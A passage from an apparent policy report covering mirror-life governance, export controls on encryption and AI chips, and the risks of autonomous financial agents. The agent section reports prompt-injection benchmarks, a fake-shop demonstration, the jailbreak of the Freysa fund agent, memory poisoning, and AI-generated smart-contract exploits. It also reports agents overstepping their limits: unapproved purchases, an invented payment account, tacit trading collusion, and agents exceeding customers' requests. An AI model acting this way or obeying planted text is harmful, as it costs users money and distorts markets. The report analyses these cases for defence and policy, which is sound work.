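"Confronting risks of mirror life" argues that nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Engineered biocontainment, a built-in weakness that stops an organism from surviving outside the laboratory, is the kind of safeguard that Asilomar relied on.

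One reason for rejecting a built-in weakness as the safeguard for mirror organisms is that an escape might be impossible to undo. Most antibiotics would not work. WHO thinks scientists could, with great difficulty, develop new drugs and vaccines for people, but probably could not protect every affected species. The other reason is deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar organisers had set aside. A built-in weakness protects against accidents, but someone who wanted a dangerous organism would leave it out. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that once one mirror organism exists, the knowledge of how to make and modify it could spread quickly, so prevention is the only reliable defence. Published AI model weights raise the same problem because others can copy and modify them.

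The argument also depends on how little people would lose. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make such molecules without mirror bacteria. WHO sees few other benefits. In the formula for comparing a ban with a repair, the benefit B is therefore close to zero. The use that would survive a ban, s, is also close to zero for now, because nobody has a mirror organism to hide. The scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is currently trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Some of them had worked towards it before deciding to stop. Few AI capabilities meet either condition. Many people use AI to find software flaws, for example, and downloadable models already provide that capability.

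Sceptics have questioned whether mirror bacteria could survive in nature, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. The scientists who issued the warning answer that the bacteria could still use some nutrients, and that without predators they might grow even on a scarce supply. This is plausible, but nobody can test it directly without making the organism. The scientists do not claim certainty, and WHO says only that catastrophic harm is plausible.

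Supporters of a ban think this uncertainty favours waiting, since the harm could be irreversible, but they also want research that would reduce the uncertainty. A presentation to the US National Academies lists the 2024 paper's recommendations, which include studying the risks openly in ways that bring nobody closer to making the bacteria. If that research showed that immune systems could cope with the bacteria, the condition for lifting the ban would be met. This condition is harder to meet than the one in 1974 because better containment alone would not satisfy it.

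There is less agreement about the steps that come before a mirror organism. "Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) supports continued work on mirror molecules for medicine and suggests that governments consider controls on precursor technologies. WHO notes that some scientists would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that builds proteins in cells. A mirror ribosome is not alive and could be useful for making medicines, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism would let a laboratory legally do nearly all of the work, while banning the ribosome would also stop research with an ordinary medical purpose.

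Most recommendations from 2025 and 2026 favour acting early, though they differ on how. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop that discussed how governance could develop alongside the science, rather than whether to do the work at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. At a Geneva panel reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the science adviser Gérard Escher preferred clear, narrow red lines to sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. The full RAND report (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start on laws and treaties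 now because they take so long, and treat medical countermeasures as a limited backup.

Governments seem to have time to act on mirror life, but few have done so thus far. WHO estimates that the ability to make it is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates ten to 30 years. The US policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it, but a private laboratory in the United States could still legally try. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had passed a law against the work by then. Scientists were divided over whether a ban was premature.

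## Trade and market evidence on export controls

An export control restricts what people in one country may sell or send to people in another. Exports leave customs records, prices and court cases, which give some idea of how much use continues despite a ban. The pauses on biological research left almost no countable evidence. Governments have also controlled computing exports for decades, so today's controls on AI chips can be compared with older cases.

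### How an export control works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of most commercial items. It publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technical know-how, and describes each by its features, such as a chip's processing power. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also writes exceptions that let exporters ship some items to some buyers without applying for a licence.

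The rule that brought Anthropic's own foreign staff under the order against Claude Fable 5 is known as the deemed export rule.

How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends on the policy officials use to review applications. Hardly anyone gets a licence under a presumption of denial, but a careful exporter has a reasonable chance under case-by-case review. BIS can switch an item between these policies without taking it off the control list.

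### The foreign availability test

A control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out the procedure in US regulations for checking this. BIS gathers the evidence, and the Secretary of Commerce decides.

Under BIS's *Foreign availability described*, an item has foreign availability when a comparable item is "available-in-fact" to a country from a non-US source, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. A brochure for a foreign product does not meet this test, and neither does a factory that can supply only a tenth of what the country wants. If the evidence meets the test, BIS must recommend that the Secretary find foreign availability, according to the eCFR. The President can still keep the control for a limited time while trying to persuade the other suppliers' governments to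 adopt it too.

This test is a legal version of marginal risk, but it measures only supply, not how much harm the item does or whether a safeguard could reduce that harm. It applies only to items that the government controls for national security reasons. According to the eCFR, it also excludes certain encryption products, for which the test would have mattered most.

### Encryption in the 1990s

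Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States kept strong encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, because its intelligence agencies wanted to go on reading foreign messages. Companies could usually export a mass-market product only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle machines to break a message from Netscape's export browser in eight days. American companies had to either sell a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, or give everyone the weak one.

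Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government rewrote its rules before they could. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appeals ruling, but it showed that controls on things people can write down, unlike controls on chips, may run into free speech law.

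Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling encryption that American companies could not export. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. In quality and actual supply, these products seem to meet the test for foreign availability. But President Clinton had exempted commercial encryption from that test when he moved it to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, on the grounds that exports could harm security even where comparable foreign products existed.

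Clinton's reasoning was better than it sounds, because a count of products does not measure how many people use them. Most computer users abroad relied on whatever encryption came with their American browser or operating system. The control could therefore keep much of the world's ordinary traffic weakly encrypted, even though anyone who cared about secrecy could buy something stronger. This also meant the control worked best against people of little interest to intelligence agencies.

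The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in 1998 that US export controls on encryption would cost the US economy between 35 and 96 billion dollars over five years. The range is wide because the estimate depends on sales that never took place. The controls also led to a lasting security weakness. Websites and browsers kept supporting the weak export modes so that old software would still work, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force modern connections to use them, in an attack called FREAK.

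In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export strong encryption in retail products to most countries after a technical review. By then it faced the court case, the foreign products and years of industry lobbying, so we can't tell which of these pressures would have been enough on its own to change the policy.

### Redrafting the controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 41 of them in 2013, that agree on common lists of arms and sensitive technology and write the lists into their own laws. In December 2013 they added systems that create, deliver or control "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. Intrusion software gets past a device's defences to take data or run someone else's commands. The countries were worried about spyware, which European companies had sold to governments that used it against dissidents.

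In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that required a licence to send these items anywhere except Canada. It also set a presumption of denial for tools that could exploit flaws their makers didn't yet know about. The draft described what a tool does, and defenders' tools do the same things as attackers' tools:

- Companies hire testers to break into their networks with programs that deliver working attacks, as spyware does.
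- A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's software often sends a working demonstration so that the company can fix it. Under the draft, that could be an export of technology for developing intrusion software.
- Because of the deemed export rule, a security team with foreign members might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw among themselves.

Licences take weeks, and attackers can exploit a new flaw within days. A spyware company outside the United States would have needed no American licence. After hundreds of objections, BIS dropped the draft and American officials went back to negotiate with the other Wassenaar members. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised the repair of Fable 5, was one of the experts who helped the American officials. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack.

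BIS published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. The rule kept the controls but added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries or most government buyers in countries the United States distrusts. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

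The 2021 rule, which came eight years after the first listing, repaired the 2015 draft by considering who receives a tool and why. It depends on exporters questioning their customers honestly, which a dishonest exporter won't do. Two weeks after publishing the rule, BIS dealt with one such case more bluntly by barring Americans from supplying NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, without a licence.

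### How many AI chips got through

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance limits, and it tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits. China bought almost $18 billion worth of one of these, the H20, before April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence to export it. The government relented in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

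BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally loosened the policy in January by moving some stronger chips out of the presumption of denial. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the change covers Nvidia's H200, and exporters must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply.

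Smugglers do not report their sales, so every total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled computing power equaled that of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

One of Epoch AI's two estimates of chip smuggling starts from indictments and press investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those allegations may be false, and other cases never come to light. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Every 100,000 chips detected would therefore imply 400,000 smuggled at a 25 percent detection rate, 1 million at 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent. The detection rate is an educated guess, based partly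 on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal there, and dealers advertise. The two calculations gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
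| ChinaTalk | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring because two of them rely on the third. The newsletter ChinaTalk built its figure on the earlier one from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its count of dealers from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about the dealers, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

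Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this gap, since a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials but has little reason to deceive Chinese ones. However, two countries' records of legal trade also often disagree, for example when goods pass through a third country, so the $3.2 billion gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it.

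*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace particular routes, including purchases by universities. This kind of work shows that a route exists but almost certainly understates how much passes along it.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting them in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and working over the internet. This was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

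The case of the Singaporean company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to tell chip smuggling from chip rental. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it could find only about 86,000. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses.

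On 19 November 2026 a new rule closed much of the rental route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 2,500 H100s at 4,732 units each. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

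The threshold applies to each data centre, or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese developer could perhaps rent 2,000 chips at each of a dozen unconnected sites. These would be adequate for running a finished model but poorly suited to training a large one.

One argument against closing this route is that the owner of a rented chip can see who the customer is and cut them off, much as the developer of a hosted model can, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. The rule could push customers to smuggle chips, which would leave the United States knowing less about what they do, or to buy from Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. Trade data can't yet show which will happen.

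### A large gap in chips and a small gap in models

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to estimate the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the rooftop cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put Horinger's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

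The control on AI chips is therefore not futile under the foreign availability test. Huawei's main chip has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times as much as an H100. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that the total computing power Huawei produces is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and say that export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of expanding.

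The gap between models is much smaller than the gap between chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with publicly available closed models on a combined index of tests. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days before 3 December.

Other measures give a longer lag. On Epoch AI's own index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train a model towards questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the fairer comparison. Raschka also notes that the American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Three months is therefore close to the lowest defensible estimate.

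Not all of the lag comes from chips. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, even though Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for.

Several things could explain how China does so well with so much less computing power. Smuggled and rented chips are part of the explanation. Developers also publish methods that others can copy, and a company that follows needs fewer experiments than one that leads. Much computing power is also used to serve customers, which test scores don't measure.

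The most disputed explanation is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer short of chips can open accounts with an American company, collect millions of its model's answers and train on them. Chip controls don't prevent this, because no chip crosses a border. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

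Outsiders can't tell how much distillation contributed without seeing the training data. But a company can only distil a model it can use, so distillation on its own should shorten a delay without ending it. American companies can also repair their safeguards against distillation by checking customers' identities and closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests. If they did this well and the gap then widened, the official's view would look stronger.

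The United States once planned to control AI models directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best of those, which amounted to something like a foreign availability test. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS said it would not enforce the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The November 2026 rule formally deleted the entry. Because companies never had to comply with the control, it provides no evidence about whether controlling weights works.

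### Delay, denial and the missing comparison

Export controls can deny a country a capability or only delay it. The encryption controls were meant to deny strong encryption, but at most they delayed when ordinary people abroad got it. The chip controls seem to have delayed Chinese models by months and Chinese data centres by years. A three-month delay helps only if defenders use it, as with the UK AI Security Institute's adaptation buffer.

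Export controls can also lose their effect sooner by giving foreign suppliers a reason to catch up. Huawei is limited partly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold, so the gap would shift from memory to computing power.

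Supporters of the controls take this as a reason to keep them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, almost a year after the US government began to allow them.

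These figures don't show how much AI computing power China would have had without the controls. Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, so China has about 9 percent of the world's total. If Chinese companies would otherwise have owned 10 percent, the controls cut their computing power by about a tenth. If they would have owned 25 percent, the controls cut it by almost two-thirds. The trade data are consistent with either case, and the count leaves out chips rented abroad.

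Comparing the years before and after the October 2022 export controls doesn't help much in estimating their effect, because ChatGPT appeared the next month and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. After Norway removed its slot machines, researchers could compare it with Sweden, but no country similar to China could still buy the chips freely.

The H20 episode is the closest thing to an experiment. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than a billion dollars' worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking H20 exports there. When the United States lifted the block, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. This fits Becker and colleagues' argument that people will mostly choose a legal product if they can get one. But China soon imposed its own restrictions on the H20, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the smugglers' customers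 came back.

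## Autonomous financial agents: what tests and incidents show

Some bank customers give an AI agent their password so that it can handle their money, although most US banks require people to log in themselves. The case for banning such agents depends partly on how they fail and on whether external limits can contain the damage.

### Five ways an agent can reach money

An agent with a customer's password uses the bank's website as a person would, reading the screen and clicking. It can do anything the customer can do there, including adding a new payee, and the bank may not realise that someone other than the customer is using the account.

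A bank interface gives software its own way into a customer's account. The customer logs in at the bank, approves a particular app and chooses what it may do, and the bank gives the app a key that works only for those purposes. Budgeting programs such as Quicken can see transactions but not make them. In Britain and the EU, licensed apps can also start payments this way, usually with the customer confirming each one.

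Card companies and technology companies began building payment tokens for agents in 2025. A token stands in for a card number and works only under set conditions. That September, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a token that works for one seller, up to a set amount, and then expires. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, adds a mandate, which is a record of instructions that the customer signs with a cryptographic key. Customers who are present sign the exact basket and price. If they will be away, they sign conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for under 200 dollars. Nobody can change the terms afterwards without invalidating the signature, so the mandate proves what the customer agreed to, though not that the purchase was sensible.

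Brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges issue keys to trading software. Many let customers set a key to allow trades but not withdrawals. A thief who controls an agent with such a key can't withdraw money directly, but may be able to make the account buy a nearly worthless asset from him at a high price.

An agent can also hold the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever has the key can move the funds, and no bank can refuse the transfer or reverse it. Some wallets can enforce a spending limit, but only if the owner sets one.

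### One payment from instruction to settlement

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill, which is for 140 dollars and is somewhere in the customer's email.

| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguard that acts here |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gives the instruction | There are two unpaid bills | A signed mandate naming the company and a maximum amount |
| The agent connects to the account | The bank mistakes it for the customer, or gives it more power than the job needs | Agent identity, read-only access |
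| The agent reads the bill | The bill is forged or contains planted instructions | A design such as CaMeL, which keeps the model that reads the email from acting |
| The agent prepares the payment | It enters 1,400 dollars, or a stranger's account number | Spending cap, approved payees |
| The customer confirms | The customer approves without looking | Human confirmation, if the customer pays attention |
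| The bank holds the payment, then sends it | Nobody notices the mistake in time | Delay, kill switch |
| The money settles in the other account | The recipient moves it on | None of the above, so the customer has to try to recover it |

Read-only access is the strictest of these safeguards and has the same effect as a ban on agent payments. It still leaves a privacy risk, because a deceived agent could send a stranger the account details it has read.

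A daily spending cap limits the loss each day, so the total loss depends on how quickly somebody notices. With a cap of 200 dollars a day and a customer who checks the account every ten days, a thief can take 2,000 dollars. A list of approved payees stops transfers to strangers, but it does much less on a shopping site, where approving the site means approving thousands of sellers.

Human confirmation becomes a weaker safeguard as agents make fewer mistakes. If an agent prepares 300 payments a year and three are wrong, the customer sees 99 correct payments for each mistake and may stop reading them before approving. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from the body that coordinates national financial regulators, suggests that firms look for "rubber-stamping", where staff always approve what an agent recommends.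 It also suggests requiring confirmation only above a set value, which leaves people fewer payments to read.

Delaying payment of a bill due next week does little harm, but a delay would make most trading pointless. A kill switch works only if someone notices the trouble first. It also requires agent identity, a marker that lets the bank tell the agent from the customer. If the agent is using the customer's password, the bank can stop it only by locking the customer out too.

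### Misread instructions

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him. OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything, and admitted that this safeguard had failed. The safeguard was at the model level. If the card company had held the payment until Fowler approved it on his phone, the agent could not have completed the purchase without him.

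Later that year Anthropic described a month-long trial in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in its office. The agent sold some goods for less than it had paid and lost money overall. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Checking accounts against an approved list would have caught the invented one, but a spending cap would not have stopped the agent from selling at a loss.

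*τ-Knowledge* (2026), from the software company Sierra, tested agents on bank-like work for simulated customers of a financial technology company. The agents had to consult about 700 linked documents before changing an account. The best models got about a quarter of the tasks right on the first attempt, and did worse when they had to succeed at the same task repeatedly. The tasks were harder than paying a bill, and the figure is probably out of date because models have improved since the test in early 2026.

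Long tasks are risky even for a reliable agent. The Financial Stability Board points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time and errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 steps has an 18 percent chance of making at least one error. Agents that check their own work do better, and many errors are harmless.

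An agent can also understand an instruction and carry it out badly. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model about 5 percent. The other four lost between 31 and 63 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the most. The combined value of the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $43,000.

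Unlike most tests, the trial used real money and real prices. But each model ran only once, so nobody can tell skill from luck, and two weeks of rising cryptocurrency prices might have reversed the ranking. The models could also use leverage. A cap like ESMA's on contracts for difference would have reduced their losses but not improved their trading decisions.

In its final guidance of October 2026, the Financial Stability Board warned that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board removed its earlier suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees".

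### Deception by planted text

AgentDojo, the set of tasks on which researchers tested CaMeL, has a banking section. It combines 16 ordinary jobs, such as paying a bill saved in a file, with nine goals for a prompt injection, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

AgentDojo tested a simple defence in which the agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads anything, and can't use others afterwards. Across the whole benchmark, this cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o from more than 50 percent to 7.5 percent. But in 17 percent of the test cases, the tools needed for the job were also enough for the attack. Payments are an example, because an agent can use the same tool to pay a bill and to send money to a thief.

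*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, tested whole markets of agents. In a typical run, 100 agents acting for customers looked for restaurants or home repairs among 300 agents acting for businesses. Some businesses cheated, using methods that ranged from fake awards to planted instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every method. GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the cheating businesses when those businesses used planted instructions.

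A rule requiring shopping agents to pass a test like this one would have blocked the models that gave all their money away but allowed Claude Sonnet 4, whereas a ban on all shopping agents would have blocked both. But the attacks in the test were fixed in advance, and real criminals would adapt theirs to the models that resisted.

The security firm Guardio built a fake Walmart website in 2025 and asked Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card number and paid without asking. In others it treated the site as suspicious or left the payment to the user. The demonstration had too few runs to give a reliable rate, but it shows that an attacker can succeed with a convincing fake shop and no hidden instructions.

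An agent called Freysa provides a rare count of real attempts to get an AI to release money. In November 2024, its creators gave it a fund of cryptocurrency, told it never to release the money, and charged the public a fee for each attempt to get it. The first 481 messages failed. The next one led Freysa to treat its function for sending money as one for receiving it, and it sent the player about 47,000 dollars. Because people paid to attack Freysa, the result overstates the danger to an ordinary account. But an agent that refuses 481 times in a row would look very safe in most tests, and Freysa still lost the whole fund because it could send it all at once.

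Attackers can also plant false information in the notes that many agents keep between tasks. Researchers at Princeton showed in 2025 that a false note could make a cryptocurrency agent send later payments to the attacker. A customer watching the conversation in which the note was planted would see nothing wrong.

Spending caps and approved payees contain most of these thefts, but they don't help when a seller influences which product the agent picks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a study led from Columbia University, showed that shopping agents favoured products in certain positions on the page, and that a seller could win a much larger share of sales by slightly rewording a product description. The customer can end up with a worse or more expensive product from a legitimate shop, even though the agent has broken no payment rule.

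### Agents that act alike or collude

Economists worry that trading programs could learn to keep prices in their favour without being told to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) with a simulated market in which several programs had some information about an asset's true value and learned by trial and error how much to trade.

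A simplified example shows why they might collude. A share costs 100 dollars, and two traders know it is worth 110. Each share they buy raises the price by two cents. If both buy 125 shares, the price rises to 105 and each makes 625 dollars. If they compete by buying 167 each, the price rises to about 106.70 and each makes about 556. But a trader who buys 188 while the other sticks to 125 makes about 703, so each is tempted to cheat.

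In the simulations, the programs learned to hold back anyway, without communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms. In one, the programs learned to punish cheating by trading aggressively for a while if the price moved further than it should have. In the example, cheating gains a trader 78 dollars once, and each round of punishment costs it 69, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. This worked when few people were trading at random, because the programs could then infer from the price what the others had done.

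The other mechanism needs no punishment. When random trading is heavy, an aggressive order sometimes loses money through bad luck. A program that learns from experience then rates aggressive trading as a bad strategy and rarely tries it again, so it never corrects the error. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade cautiously and earn more than they would by competing.

Both mechanisms hurt other investors, because prices reflect less of the information the programs have. The programs were simple learners trained in an artificial market for far more rounds than a firm could afford to run with real money. Real firms use different methods and change them often, which would probably make collusion harder to sustain. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that anyone was using generative AI for fully autonomous trading, although firms were exploring agents that read the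 news, produce signals and prepare orders.

External limits on each account would not catch this kind of collusion. The programs in the example make more money by buying fewer shares, so they would stay well under any cap on order size. A supervisor would have to compare prices and trades across firms and decide what to do about a pattern that nobody had agreed to.

Agents that share a bias can also move a market. In the Microsoft simulation, customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If real shopping agents behaved like this, businesses would compete on speed and let quality fall. The problem comes from many agents using the same few models, so a customer can't fix it by choosing a careful agent.

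AI traders might not copy one another more than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic laboratory experiment in which people can either trust their own information or copy earlier traders. The AI models copied less often than the human subjects had. But the experiment gave each model its own private information, and agents that run on the same model and read the same news have much less of it.

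### Criminal use

A criminal can run an agent without safeguards, so protection has to come from the accounts it attacks.

In December 2025, Anthropic and research partners tested how well AI models could exploit mistakes in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. The researchers collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and had ten models attack them on a copy of the blockchain, so that nobody lost any money. The models produced working exploits for just over half. For contracts that attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced exploits worth $4.6 million.

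The researchers then gave two of the models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth 3,694 dollars in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost 3,476 dollars, so a thief would barely have broken even. AI has become much cheaper and more capable since then, so the same attack would probably be more profitable now. Defenders can run the same search at the same price before they publish a contract.

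Criminals also use AI to deceive the people who approve payments. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues and then made 15 transfers totaling about 25 million dollars. No autonomous agent moved the money, but the case shows that human confirmation can fail as badly as a model can, particularly when an attacker can make a false request look familiar.

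Payment limits are weaker against money laundering than against theft. A launderer controls the accounts at both ends, so no victim notices a loss, and an agent could split a large sum into many payments below the cap. Banks have to look for patterns across accounts, and AI helps with that too. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank whose agent watches for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to block them. Staff approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses were more than 20 percent lower in the first half of the 2026 financial year than a year earlier.

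The bank had no comparison group, so some of that fall may have other causes. Still, the agent did useful work without being able to move money or change a rule itself.

### How many firms use agents

The most quoted adoption figure is that 52 percent of financial-sector respondents are actively adopting agents. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) covers the Financial Stability Board's June draft, but credits the figure to a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The 52 percent combines 29 percent who were running pilots and 23 percent who had gone further.

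That survey, published as the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and drew 628 responses from 151 countries and territories, according to Fintech News. Some came from regulators and companies that sell AI. FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases* lists 203 fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services) and 149 traditional institutions among the financial firms. Fintechs therefore made up 58 percent of these firms, far more than their share of the world's money. Firms interested in AI may also have been more willing to answer.

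The figure also covers any use of agents. Reuters lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as existing uses, and most of that work involves no payments. Because the figure counts firms, it doesn't show how many customers have connected their own agents to their accounts.

### Agents in US bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks had found outside agents operating inside customer accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent permission and a password. Some agents had also contacted call centres or tried to do things that seemed to go beyond what the customer had asked.

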